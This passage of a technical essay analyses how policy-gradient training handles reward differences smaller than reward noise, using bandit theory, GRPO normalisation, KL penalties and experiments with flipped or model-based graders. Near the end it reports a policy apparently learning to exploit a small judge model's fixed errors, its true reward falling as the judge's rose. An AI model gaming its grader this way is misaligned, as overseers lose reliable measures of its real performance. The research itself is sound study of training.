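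Lattimore gives an informal calculation of how the gap between A and B grows during this phase, for bad actions that are worse by 1 and noise with a standard deviation of 1. Let s be the sum of the two good actions' scores, which rises as the bad actions lose probability. While the gap is small, it approximately follows a bell curve with a mean of 2Δ(e^(s/2) − 1) and a variance of η(e^s − 1). The feedback magnifies both the true difference and the early noise, and the ratio of the mean to the standard deviation approaches 2Δ/√η as s grows. With Δ = 0.01 and η = 0.01, this ratio is 0.2, so A wins about 58 percent of the time, compared with 99 percent in the two-action town at the same learning rate. For A to win about 98 percent of the time, the ratio must be 2, which requires a learning rate of Δ², or 0.0001.

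The formal theorem states that the expected regret is proportional to nΔ, where n is the number of choices. An agent that always took B would lose exactly nΔ, so the result means that a fixed share of runs stay wrong for most or all of the n choices. It rests on these assumptions:

- The algorithm runs in continuous time.
- One action is best, one is worse by Δ, and all the others are worse by 1.
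- The number of actions, k, is at least a constant times log(n/Δ).
- Only the two good actions have noisy rewards.
- The learning rate lies between a constant times Δ² and a constant divided by k.

Lattimore restricts the noise to two actions to simplify the proof and says the argument also works when all actions are noisy. Simulations of the ordinary step-by-step algorithm with Δ = 0.002 show the same behaviour. The number of actions does seem to matter. Lattimore believes the result fails with only three, and a further simulation partly supports this.

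Lattimore also proves that a small enough learning rate prevents the problem. If η is at most Δ²/(8 log(2n²)), the regret is at most of order k log(k) log(n)/η. *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) extends this to the step-by-step algorithm and allows several actions to tie for best. Its permitted learning rate is proportional to Δ²/Δ_max, where Δ is the smallest gap and Δ_max the largest, so the severe Δ² requirement comes from mixing small gaps with large ones. If every inferior action has the same gap, a rate of order Δ is small enough, apart from a logarithmic factor.

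These guarantees are weak at realistic scales. For Δ = 0.01 and a billion choices, the continuous-time theorem requires a learning rate of about 0.0000003. With ten actions, the regret bound k log(k) log(n)/η is then about 1.6 billion, more than the agent would lose by taking the worst action every time. The theorem describes regret over extremely long training, but it doesn't guarantee that a developer with a billion samples will get the better action.

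A language model choosing a response is probably more like the twenty-action town than the two-action one, because most possible responses to a prompt are bad and several good ones are nearly equal. The comparison is loose, since pretraining has already made most bad responses improbable and the model doesn't have a separate score for every response.

Lattimore suggests starting with a very small learning rate and increasing it later. The small rate is needed mainly while the policy gives A and B similar probabilities. Once A is clearly more probable, a larger rate would do little harm. But it is hard to tell when to increase the rate, because the best action is not known during training.

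### Reconciling the results

Mei and colleagues prove that the policy always converges to the best action eventually, and Lattimore proves regret proportional to nΔ. These results are compatible because Mei and colleagues fix the number of actions and let training continue forever, whereas Lattimore's theorem requires more actions as n increases. For a given number of actions, the theorem therefore covers only a limited range of n, though the upper end of that range grows exponentially with the number of actions. Lattimore acknowledges that the policy does eventually learn beyond this range.

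A more recent result seems harder to reconcile with Lattimore's theorem. In *Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits*, Jia and Ouyang (2026) study the same continuous-time process and prove logarithmic regret whenever the learning rate η is below 2Δ/(kσ²), the threshold that Baudry and colleagues conjectured. With ten actions in the town, this permits a learning rate of 0.002, which is thousands of times larger than Lattimore's condition allows. It is also within the range where Lattimore's theorem implies that training can fail.

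The explanation seems to be the constant that Jia and Ouyang add to the logarithm, which contains a factor of (1 + C)^(k − 1), where C is at least the largest gap divided by the smallest. If the largest gap is 1 and the smallest is 0.01, C is at least 100, and with ten actions (k = 10) the factor is at least 10^18. The bound is therefore uninformative until the agent has made about that many choices. Lattimore's theorem applies to much shorter horizons, so the two results do not appear to conflict. (Jia and Ouyang describe Lattimore's lower bound as logarithmic, but the theorem gives nΔ.) Their looser condition helps in the very long run, but it does not reduce the risk of arbitrary commitment in any feasible amount of training.

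### Dividing by the spread of the group

Practical algorithms often rescale rewards before using them. The standard form of GRPO, for example, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a grader gives four responses scores of 0.701, 0.700, 0.700 and 0.699. The average is 0.700 and the standard deviation is about 0.0007, so the advantages are about +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Scores of 1.0, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.0 would produce the same advantages.

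Dividing a true difference and the noise around it by the same number leaves the signal-to-noise ratio unchanged. It has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate for that prompt, in this case by about 1,400. What the policy learns depends on where the difference of 0.001 came from.

If the grader always gives the same response the same score, and the scores reflect real value, training responds as strongly to a difference of 0.001 as to one of 0.5. Reinforcement learning can therefore magnify small differences instead of overlooking them. It can also magnify a consistent grading error. If the extra 0.001 comes from a slight bias towards longer answers, the policy learns to write longer answers just as quickly, which is one reason for the later experiments on over-sensitive reward models.

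If the measured reward difference is noise that is redrawn each time, dividing by its size speeds up the policy's random walk. Suppose two responses have true values that differ by Δ = 0.000007, and the noise has a standard deviation of σ = 0.0007. Without the division, a learning rate of 0.1 is far below the threshold of Δ/σ², which is about 14. The policy would drift safely to the better response, but only after about 77 million updates, so in practice nothing would happen. With the division, the noise is about 1 and the difference about 0.01. The threshold falls to about 0.04, even allowing for four responses in each update, so the same learning rate could make the policy commit to either response by chance.

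In the town itself, the division would change little, because the standard deviation of a group's rewards is already about 1.

Normalisation also changes how training weighs one situation against another. An impersonal aggregate objective would count a gain of 0.5 in one situation as 500 times as important as a gain of 0.001 in another. Dividing each group's rewards by their own spread gives both gains the same influence on the network's shared parameters. This is nearly the reverse of the approach taken by Farahmand and colleagues, who weighted mistakes by how much value they lost. An agent trained with normalisation might be very sensitive to small differences within a situation and still make poor trade-offs between situations.

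### What a KL penalty leaves of a small difference

With a KL penalty, the quantity to maximise is the expected reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the policy from the reference policy, which is usually the model as it was before this stage of training. Write r(a) for the expected reward of action a, π(a) for its probability under the policy and π_ref(a) for its probability under the reference. The objective is

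Σ π(a) r(a) − β Σ π(a) ln(π(a)/π_ref(a)).

To find the best policy, define

π*(a) = π_ref(a) × e^(r(a)/β) / S,

where S is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging gives r(a) = β ln(π*(a)/π_ref(a)) + β ln S. Substituting this into the objective cancels the reference policy and leaves

β ln S − β × (the divergence of π from π*).

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique optimum. Under π*, the odds of A against B are therefore the reference odds multiplied by e^(Δ/β).

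With Δ = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the multiplier is e^0.1, or 1.105. If the reference gives A and B equal probability, the best policy takes A 52.5 percent of the time. This matches the result for the entropy bonus described earlier, which is the special case of an even reference. If the reference gives A 30 percent, the best policy gives it 32 percent and still usually takes B. The formula does not include the noise σ, so these results already assume perfect data, and more samples would not change them. To get A to 99 percent from an even reference, developers would have to reduce β to about 0.002 or increase Δ to 0.46.

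For a small difference Δ, the benefit is roughly proportional to Δ². From an even start, Δ raises A's probability by about Δ/(4β), and each extra choice of A is worth Δ, so the gain over tossing a coin is about Δ²/(4β) per choice.

With noisy rewards, a training run fluctuates around the best policy instead of settling on it. The penalty adds a pull towards the reference, so the average change in the gap from an even reference becomes 2η × p(1 − p) × (Δ − βZ), while the variance stays the same. The gap then fluctuates around Δ/β with a standard deviation of roughly σ√(η/β), as long as this is small. In the town, with β = 0.1 and η = 0.001, the gap has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.1. A's probability is between about 50 and 55 percent two-thirds of the time, and there is a 16 percent chance that the policy slightly favours B. With η = 0.1 the approximation is less accurate, but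 a fuller calculation gives a typical range of about 25 to 80 percent for A's probability. The penalty keeps the policy from permanently favouring either action, but with a large learning rate, the finished model's preference could still depend on when training stopped.

### Which outcome to expect

The policy moves appreciably only with enough training. Starting from equal probabilities, N updates give the gap between A and B a random spread of about ησ√N. With η = 0.001 and 1,000 updates in the town, this is 0.03, which changes A's probability by less than one percentage point. The policy stays close to its initial probabilities, whatever they were. Dividing by the group's spread can make the policy move more when the rewards in a group are nearly equal. It then learns the difference if it is real and consistent, or drifts if it is noise.

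The policy commits to an arbitrary action only if it moves further and the learning rate is too large for the difference Δ. With two actions, too large means well above Δ/σ², where σ is the standard deviation of the reward noise. With many bad actions, it can mean anything much above Δ² when σ is about 1. A KL penalty or entropy bonus with coefficient β produces a weak preference that is correct on average, but in a single run it can favor either action if the learning rate is large compared with β.

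The fourth step of the negative argument, that training produces no reliable disposition to take A, is therefore true of some training runs but not others. With two actions, no KL penalty and a learning rate of 0.005, the policy settles on A nearly every time after about 765,000 updates. The step must assume fewer updates, a larger learning rate or a stronger penalty than this, in addition to assuming that nothing carries over from other situations.

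## Learning a small difference from larger ones

The main reply to the negative argument is that a policy need not learn about each choice only from that choice's own rewards. If an action's value depends on a feature such as the number of people it helps, the policy can learn how much helping one more person is worth from actions that differ widely in that number. It can then rank two actions when one helps just one more person than the other.

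### One slope for every choice

Suppose the town also fights illness with leaflets about handwashing. Campaigns come in many sizes, and every thousand leaflets avoids 0.1 days of illness on average. If x is the number of leaflets in thousands, the reward is

w × x + noise,

where w is 0.1 and σ is still 1. An analyst records 10,000 campaigns, whose sizes vary with a standard deviation of a thousand leaflets, and fits a straight line to the record. The estimated slope has a standard error of σ/√10,000, or 0.01. The true slope is ten standard errors above zero, so the analyst is practically certain to find that more leaflets are better.

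If two campaigns differ by one leaflet, their x differs by 0.001 and their value by 0.0001 days. The fitted line predicts a higher value for the larger campaign, even if the analyst has no record of either. Comparing them directly would take about 770 million trials of each.

This ranking depends only on the sign of the slope, and about 384 observations are enough to get the sign right 97.5 percent of the time. The (σ/Δ)² law still holds, but the relevant difference is now the 0.1 days that a thousand leaflets are worth. Kaufmann and colleagues' lower bound depended on an imaginary town in which the worse action is slightly better. If the straight line is correct, that town would need a negative slope, which would also change the rewards of all the other campaigns, so a few hundred records can rule it out.

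Policy gradient can use the same structure if the policy gives each campaign a score of θ × x, with one parameter θ for all campaigns. After each draw, θ changes by the product of η, the advantage estimate, and the chosen campaign's x minus the policy's average x. If training offers pairs of campaigns that are a thousand leaflets apart and η = 0.1, the random-walk formula from the two-action town gives a 0.01 percent chance that the smaller campaign reaches a probability of 99 percent before the larger one does. If the policy instead had separate scores for two campaigns one leaflet apart, the chance would be 49.9 percent.

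A policy with a positive θ can still be almost indifferent to a single leaflet. If θ is 10, the odds in favour of adding a thousand leaflets are about 22,000 to 1, but the policy adds a single leaflet only 50.25 percent of the time. To reach 99 percent, θ would have to be about 4,600. Training on large differences will not raise it that far, because the updates almost stop once the policy is nearly certain. An agent that always takes its most probable action would still add the leaflet every time, while one that samples from its probabilities would have a correct but very weak preference. The outcome therefore depends partly on how developers set the finished policy to choose actions.

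### What theory guarantees for shared features

Mei and colleagues proved that policy gradient eventually finds the best action when each action has a separate score. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (Lin, Mei and colleagues, 2025) extends this guarantee to policies with shared features. Each action has a fixed list of features, its score is a weighted sum of them, and training adjusts only the weights. Under the same conditions on the rewards as before, the guarantee again holds at any constant learning rate if the features meet a geometric condition. The features don't need to be able to reproduce the rewards exactly.

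To state the condition, write φ(a) for the list of features of action a. For any action i that is better than both j and k, the inner product

(φ(i) − φ(j)) · (φ(best) − φ(k))

must not be negative, and it must be positive if i is the best action or if j and k are the same. In other words, learning that a better action beats a worse one must not lower the best action's score relative to an inferior one. With a single feature, the condition holds whenever the feature puts the actions in the same order as their rewards. The leaflets satisfy it.

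It can fail with two features, even without noise. Lin and colleagues give an example with three actions worth 12, 8 and 4, whose features are (8, 0), (2, 5) and (2, 1). Weights of 1.5 and 1 reproduce the rewards exactly. But if the policy starts out choosing mostly between the second and third actions, learning that the second is better moves the weights in the direction (0, 4), the difference between those actions' features. Adding (0, 4) to the weights raises the second action's score by 20 and the third's by 4, but leaves the best action's score unchanged. Lin and colleagues prove that from some starting points the policy never converges to the best action, at any learning rate, even when the algorithm is given the exact average rewards.

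*Ordering-based Conditions for Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) proposed a different condition for the same algorithm, but Lin and colleagues report that a counterexample later showed it was insufficient.

As with separate scores, the guarantee sets no time limit. Lin and colleagues prove that the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/T after T updates, but this requires a learning rate that falls steeply as the smallest gap between any two actions narrows. Take three campaigns with x at −1, 1 and 1.001, measured from the average size, and let each reward be +1 or −1, with averages of −0.1, 0.1 and 0.1001. Their formula then permits a learning rate of about 4 × 10⁻³⁵. The bound also contains a constant that depends on how improbable the best action becomes during training, and in the worst case convergence can take exponential time. These results cover only the actions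 that the policy trains on. The sign of θ determines how the policy ranks campaigns it has never tried, and that ranking is reliable only if value rises with x everywhere.

### When other differences swamp the small one

Real options usually differ in more than one way. Suppose the leaflets also vary in print size, which has no effect on illness. The analyst doesn't know this and must estimate a second slope for print size, again with a standard error of 0.01. If two campaigns differ by one leaflet and by one standard deviation of print size, the error from print size is typically 0.01 days, a hundred times the value of the leaflet.

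| Difference in print size (standard deviations) | Chance of ranking the extra leaflet correctly after 10,000 observations |
|---|---|
| 0 | nearly 100% |
| 0.005 | 97.5% |
| 0.01 | 84% |
| 0.1 | 54% |
| 1 | 50.4% |

The analyst would need about 384 million observations to raise the last row to 97.5 percent, so most of the saving disappears. The extra leaflet reliably determines the choice only when everything else is almost equal. More features make this worse, and if a hundred irrelevant ones each differ by one standard deviation, the typical error grows to 0.1 days.

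Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, state the general rule that a learned score ranks two options correctly if the error in their estimated difference is smaller than the true difference. The errors in the two scores can be large as long as they are nearly equal, because they then cancel in the difference. Most of the errors do cancel when the two options differ in only one small respect.

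Even when other features matter, the leaflet still has some influence. Suppose print size also affects illness, with the same slope of 0.1 as leaflets, and pairs of campaigns differ at random in both. Adding one leaflet to a campaign then changes the agent's choice in about 2 cases in 10,000, when the two campaigns were almost exactly tied.

### When the learned function is not a straight line

The analyst assumed that each leaflet is worth the same, but a neural network has to learn the shape of the function too, and it might learn one that flattens out. If its score rises with the logarithm of the number of leaflets, going from 10 to 11 raises the score about 480 times as much as going from 5,000 to 5,001, whereas an impersonal sum counts both additions equally. The network would still choose 5,001 over 5,000 when all else is equal, but a much smaller error elsewhere would now reverse the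 choice. *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (2025) gives some reason to expect flattening, although it tested judgments of similarity rather than value. When language models were asked how similar two numbers were, the difference between the logarithms explained their answers better than the ordinary difference did.

The function might also contain thresholds. A policy that counts only complete hundreds of leaflets treats 5,001 and 5,002 as equally good, but overvalues the leaflet that completes a hundred.

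A third possibility is that the network learns something correlated with the number of leaflets, such as budget. Larger campaigns usually have larger budgets, so a policy that learned to prefer large budgets would do well in training but ignore an extra leaflet that cost nothing. If the correlation between leaflets and budget is 0.999, the standard error of the leaflet slope after 10,000 observations rises from 0.01 to 0.22, and the estimated slope has the correct sign only 67 percent of the time. About 192,000 observations would bring this back to 97.5 percent. That is still far fewer than direct comparison requires, but if the correlation is perfect, no amount of data can separate the effect of leaflets from that of budget.

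Training on large differences can create this problem. Developers of language models often train a reward model, a network that learns from people's comparisons of responses and then supplies the rewards. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a deep learning textbook, warns that if all the rejected responses are obviously bad, the data may teach coarse preferences about format or refusal instead of subtle truthfulness. *RightDiff* (2026) describes RM-Bench, a standard test for reward models, as targeting this combination of insensitivity to subtle differences in content and susceptibility to style.

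Sharing parameters can also damage small differences directly. Van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli (2019), in *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on a chain of 50 states where moving left was always best. The agents estimated action values using either a separate entry for every state or features that each covered several neighbouring states. Agents with separate entries did well at every discount factor. Although the shared features could represent the correct values exactly, the performance of agents using them collapsed below a certain discount factor. Wider features raised this threshold.

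A low discount factor makes action gaps small in states far from the reward. Van Seijen and colleagues concluded that the trouble with low discount factors came from gaps of very different sizes in different states, rather than from small gaps alone. Multiplying all the rewards by 100 made no significant difference, and neither did raising all the values by 100, which made the gaps smaller relative to the values. Shared features probably spread errors from states with wide gaps, where they are harmless, to states with narrow gaps, where they reverse the ranking of actions. Learning the values on a logarithmic scale made the gaps more even and allowed much lower discount factors. It also required a correction for noise, because the average of the logarithms of noisy rewards is lower than the logarithm of their average.

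These agents learned values, so the result may not carry over to policy-gradient methods. But it shows that a network can have features fine enough to represent a small difference and still get that difference wrong because of how it learns larger ones. *Bound by semanticity* (2025) describes a related trade-off between treating similar items alike and telling them apart. In an image network trained on bird species with a loss that combined the two tasks, changing each task's weight in the loss shifted the balance between them.

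### Do trained networks rank finer differences than they trained on?

No published experiment appears to have trained networks by reinforcement learning only on large differences and then tested them on much smaller ones. The closest evidence comes from networks that learn from comparisons and from language models that compare numbers.

Pukdee and colleagues trained small networks on comparisons among 16 items with known scores. In a second version of the task, they replaced the scores with evenly spaced ranks, which kept the order but widened the smallest gaps. With few comparisons, the networks learned the order much better from the ranks, especially for the 10 percent of pairs that had been closest. This advantage shrank with more data. Close pairs were therefore the hardest to learn, but the networks did learn them. Because the training data included these pairs, the experiment does not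 isolate what the networks inferred from the large gaps.

Two other studies suggest that large differences are better training material. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) reports that language models trained directly on pairs of responses with large score gaps won more comparisons on a standard benchmark than models trained on pairs with small gaps, which gave weaker and less stable signals. In simulations for *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025), researchers replaced between 10 and 80 percent of the comparisons with near-ties, in which the preferred option won only 40 to 60 percent of the time. Regret rose with the share of near-ties. But both studies measured overall performance, which a model could improve by getting the large differences right while still ranking the small ones at random.

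Large gaps are also not enough if the training data come from the wrong kind of situation. Pukdee and colleagues trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them all on general instruction-following. Two datasets that concentrate on safety produced larger average differences in score than a third, SHP, but lower accuracy, at 74 and 75 percent against 78 percent for SHP. The safety comparisons contained less information about the differences that mattered in the test.

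Comparing numbers is a cleaner test of sensitivity to small differences, because the right answers contain no noise. In *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026), a model had to pick the larger of two three-digit numbers after seeing 8,192 examples. It was right 97 percent of the time when one number was half the other, but only 68 percent of the time when they differed by a fifteenth. If the model had fully generalised the rule, its accuracy would not have fallen as the numbers got closer.

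*LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) looked for the source of such errors inside language models. It trained probes, simple functions that read a quantity from a network's internal activity, to estimate the size of each number. When two numbers were within about 15 percent of each other, these estimates were too noisy to rank them better than chance. Probes trained to identify the larger number directly were usually more accurate, although they also did worse on close numbers. A network may therefore contain a direct comparison of two quantities that is more precise than its separate estimates of them. This matters for the shared-feature argument because a policy that represents the difference between two options directly can avoid some of the error in scoring each one.

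Unlike the town's agent, these networks did not learn their comparisons from noisy rewards. Their results support the idea that a network can learn an order from large differences, but not the assumption that the order stays equally reliable at every scale.

### Calculating the totals

A language model could also rank A and B by writing out an estimate of each total and choosing the larger. Training on choices where the totals differ more, such as 7 and 5, might reinforce this procedure, which works just as well for 5.01 and 5.00. The small difference would then never have to show up in the rewards. If two actions differ by 2 days of illness and σ is 1, a policy that calculates correctly avoids an average of one more day per choice than one that chooses at random. About a dozen trials of each policy would be enough to reveal the advantage.

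Hanna and Corrado (2025), in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, analyse when training selects steps of this kind, which earn no reward and change nothing outside the agent, but affect what it does next. They prove that a standard step of policy improvement switches from acting to thinking only if the existing policy earns more after the thought than without it. Training can therefore amplify calculation only in a model that already chooses better after calculating. They report that open language models meet this condition.

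In their model, the agent also has a reason to stop calculating. With a discount factor below 1, the optimal policy never thinks, because each thinking step delays a reward it could get by taking the same action immediately. In their example, an agent on a line of ten positions starts with a bad way of acting and a good one, and a thinking step switches it to the good one. After one round of improvement, the agent has learned to think first. After four rounds it thinks only when far from the goal, and after ten it goes straight there without thinking.

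This makes it difficult to learn the procedure on large stakes. If the right choice is obvious, the model can soon make it without calculating, and if thinking reduces the reward at all, training then teaches the model to stop calculating. When the stakes are small, calculating helps the model choose correctly but adds very little reward. In the choice between A and B in the town, calculating avoids only 0.005 days more than guessing. If the delay from calculating reduces the value of a 5-day reward by more than 0.1 percent, guessing earns more.

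The difficulty disappears if training does not penalize thinking. It also largely disappears if the model is rewarded for choosing the larger total, because a correct choice then gets the same reward however small the difference is. Training on arithmetic problems with exact answers could make a model more sensitive to small differences than training on the outcomes themselves, provided the model applies the procedure it learned when it acts.

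Calculation is also only as accurate as its inputs. If a prompt gives the two averages as 5.01 and 5.00, the model only needs to compare them. If the model has to estimate the averages from experience, with unrelated errors of around 0.1 days for A and B, it will rank A first only about 53 percent of the time, even if its arithmetic is careful.

### What would show that a model calculates

Written arithmetic is weak evidence by itself of how a model decides, because the model might not use the calculation to make its choice. In *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (2025), a model received one reward for predicting people's choices between risky options and another for presenting its reasoning in the required format. It reached the maximum format reward within the first few training steps, while its predictions improved gradually. The study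 therefore treats whether the reasoning causally influences the predictions as a separate question.

A direct test is to change one of the totals in the model's reasoning and let it continue. If the model calculates, its choice should switch when the altered total crosses the other one, whether that takes a change of 0.02 days or 2 days. Multiplying every quantity by a thousand or converting days into hours should not change its choices. When the prompt gives exact inputs, accuracy should not fall as the difference shrinks, unless the smaller difference also makes the arithmetic longer.

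Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, show how models can fail such tests. They asked seven open models questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger, and allowed only short answers. Accuracy was high when the quantities were far apart and fell sharply when they were close. For close pairs of metric lengths, the true difference on a common scale explained 2 percent of the variation in how strongly one of the models preferred each answer. Two crude cues, which number is larger and which unit is larger, explained 76 percent.

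They also located parts of the models' internal activity that corresponded to a candidate variable, replaced them with the same parts from a different question, and checked whether the answer changed as it would if the model used that variable. Replacing the activity for the difference in numbers and the difference in units controlled the answer better than replacing the activity for the quantities converted to a common scale. The opposite would be expected if the models had converted both quantities and compared them. The converted quantities had some influence, so the models may have combined some conversion with the cues from numbers and units. Sasaki and colleagues caution that the method is hard to apply to models that reason at length, because the relevant information may be spread over many words.

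Models that can calculate expected value do not always do so. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) let language models decline questions on which a right answer earned 1 point and a wrong answer lost 8. In one sampled response, a model with 95 percent confidence calculated that answering was worth 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55 points and chose to answer. In another, with the same confidence, a model argued without any arithmetic that the potential loss outweighed the gain. Calculating expected value makes a model sensitive to small differences only if the model does it when the stakes are small, and behavior at one scale may not predict behavior at another. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026), for example, found that four frontier models became more risk-averse as the sums of money grew.

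The most informative experiment would train several copies of a model only on large value differences, allowing some copies but not others to write out totals, and then test them all on differences far below the reward noise. If only the copies that wrote out totals stayed accurate, and their choices changed to match when experimenters altered those totals, the sensitivity would have come from the calculation. If both groups stayed accurate, the shared-feature explanation would be more likely.

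## Training experiments with noisy graders and shared team rewards

Most controlled experiments on reward noise start from a large difference, such as the one between a working program and a broken one, and then make the grader less reliable. This shrinks the difference in expected reward but leaves the true difference large, whereas in the town's problem the true difference is itself small.

### How flipped verdicts shrink a difference

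If a grader gives 1 to a right answer and 0 to a wrong one, but flips each verdict with probability p, right answers score 1 − p on average and wrong ones score p. The gap between them therefore falls from 1 to 1 − 2p, while the standard deviation of a single verdict is √(p(1 − p)). At p = 0.4, the gap is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.49. The analyst's formula gives the number of verdicts needed on each kind of answer to tell right answers from wrong ones 97.5 percent of the time.

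| Flip probability p | Expected gap | Standard deviation divided by gap | Verdicts needed on each kind of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 2.4 | 46 |
| 0.45 | 0.1 | 5 | 190 |
| 0.49 | 0.02 | 25 | 4,800 |
| 0.4975 | 0.005 | 100 | 77,000 |

A grader would have to flip 49.75 percent of its verdicts to make right and wrong answers as hard to tell apart as A and B in the town. The experiments below mostly stop at 40 percent or skip to 50. Success at 40 percent is therefore evidence about a large difference under heavy noise, but it doesn't show what happens when the ratio of noise to gap is forty times higher.

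Flipped grades do far more harm when the true difference is small. Suppose one way of solving a problem gives the right answer 71 percent of the time and another 70 percent. With a perfect grader, an analyst needs about 16,000 trials of each to tell them apart. If the grader flips each grade with probability p = 0.4, the gap shrinks from 0.01 to 0.002 and the analyst needs about 480,000 trials of each.

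### An experiment with flipped unit tests

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B, an open language model, to write short Python programs. They used GRPO without a KL penalty on 374 problems, each with three unit tests. The model wrote 16 programs per problem, and each program was rewarded for the share of tests it passed. In the main experiment, each time a problem came up, the researchers reversed every test result for all 16 programs together with probability p. They evaluated the trained models on 90 other problems with correct test results.

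| Flip probability p | Training runs | Average reward late in training | Difference from no noise, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.890 | |
| 0.10 | 6 | 0.884 | −0.6 (−3.0 to +1.8) |
| 0.20 | 4 | 0.884 | −0.6 (−2.9 to +1.8) |
| 0.30 | 4 | 0.870 | −2.0 (−4.2 to +0.2) |
| 0.40 | 4 | 0.806 | −8.4 (−13.1 to −3.8) |
| 0.50 | 4 | 0.355 | −53.5 (−107.3 to +0.3) |

These figures are average rewards, not the share of fully correct programs. The model scored 0.487 before training, so at p = 0.4 it still improved about four-fifths as much as it did without noise. The intervals reflect variation between training runs on the same 90 problems, and even at p = 0.1 they are wide enough to allow a loss of about three points.

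The formula for the gap applies to this experiment, but the standard deviation of 0.49 does not, because the errors within a group are not independent. If the group escapes the flip, its update is the same as in clean training. If the flip occurs, every advantage changes sign and the update points the wrong way. On average, the update keeps its direction and a share 1 − 2p of its size. (This holds before clipping, GRPO's limit on how far one update can move the policy, and for groups in which every response contains code.)

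A simple count may help explain why the losses rise so steeply after p = 0.3. Training ran for about 260 steps with 48 problems each, so each problem came up roughly 33 times. Over those repetitions, reversed groups would outnumber correct ones on fewer than 0.01 percent of problems at p = 0.2, 0.8 percent at p = 0.3 and 12 percent at p = 0.4. The comparison is rough because it assumes the model learns each problem separately, when in fact problems share parameters, and because a group provides no signal once all its programs pass.

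At p = 0.5, the rewards still carry information even though the test results carry none on average, because a response without a block of code earned −0.25 and the researchers never flipped this penalty. Late-training reward also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.34. Policies that drift without direction could end up this far apart, but we can't tell from the averages which policy each run had settled on.

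Noise may also weaken a model's preference for correct programs without destroying its ability to write them. At p = 0.4, the share of problems the model solved in a single attempt peaked at 76 percent, compared with 81 percent without noise. When the model had 16 attempts, the share peaked at 89 percent in both cases. This comparison used only two runs per setting.

### Noise between equally good answers

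Plesner and colleagues also compared several ways of adding errors, all at p = 0.1. Reversing results for the whole group gave a best reward of about 0.89, close to the 0.900 of clean training. Reversing every result for individual programs gave 0.864, and reversing individual test results gave 0.854. A second model, GLM4 9B, showed a similar pattern. Most of these settings had only one or two runs.

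One likely reason is that the methods treat ties differently. When all 16 programs pass every test, reversing the whole group makes them all fail equally, so there is no update. If an error affects only one program, the group contains 15 rewards of 1 and one of 0. GRPO's normalisation then gives the misgraded program an advantage of −3.75 and each of the others +0.25, so training pushes strongly against a program that is as good as the rest. Such groups are common late in training, when most programs pass.

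Another variation changes the noise around the expected gap without changing the gap itself. For each group, one random decision determined whether all passes became failures, and a second, independent one determined whether all failures became passes. If only one of these changes happened, every program got the same reward and the group produced no update. With both probabilities at 0.4, 36 percent of groups stay intact, 16 percent have their rewards reversed and 48 percent produce no update. The expected update is the same as with a single flip at p = 0.4, but its variance is half as large. The best reward was 0.851, compared with 0.817 for the single flip. At probabilities of 0.5, it was 0.781 compared with 0.599. The improvement is what one would expect from the σ/Δ ratio, but the two-decision design had only one random seed per setting, and the difference at 0.4 is no larger than the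 typical variation between runs.

All these errors were fresh noise. To test realistic graders, Plesner and colleagues replaced the unit tests with language models that predicted whether each test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the trained model's best reward was 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, its reward reached 0.704 early in training and then fell to 0.652, while the reward from the judge kept rising. The judges ran at a temperature of 0, which removes deliberate randomness, so they should repeat the same mistake on the same program. The decline is consistent with the policy learning to exploit these fixed errors. However, there was only one run per judge, and the two judges differed in many ways besides their error rates.

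### When noise slows, stops or reverses learning

In *Rate or Fate?*, each verdict flips independently, so the gap and the standard deviation calculated above both apply. If both kinds of error have probability p, the factor J introduced earlier is 1 − 2p. For GRPO with one kind of right answer and one kind of wrong answer, the probability b of a wrong answer changes at the average rate

−η × (J/σ) × b²(1 − b)²,

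where σ is the standard deviation of the noisy reward at that point in training. When J is positive, b falls towards zero, and more noise only makes it fall more slowly. When J is zero, the policy only drifts, and when J is negative, training favours wrong answers.

The experiments trained Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems, with eight responses per problem, no KL penalty, and five runs per setting. Accuracy on new problems started at 12.8 percent.

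| J | Wrong answers passed | Right answers failed | Accuracy after training | Gain relative to clean training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | 73% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | 40% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | 23% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | 8% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% | negative |

The gains are roughly proportional to J, as they would be if noise only slowed learning. But training stopped after two passes through the data, so the results do not show that the noisy runs would eventually catch up. At J = 0.3, passing wrong answers did more damage than failing right ones, so J alone does not determine the speed of learning.

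Of these experiments, the one in the last row comes closest to testing a small difference. The grader passed 50 percent of right answers and 60 percent of wrong ones, so the noise was about five times the gap. The model still learned from that gap, and lost almost all its ability to solve the problems. The true gap may have grown during training, because overlong responses automatically earned zero and a failing model may write more of them. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that policy gradient is unaffected by any difference well below the noise. But a ratio of five is still far below the town's ratio of a hundred.

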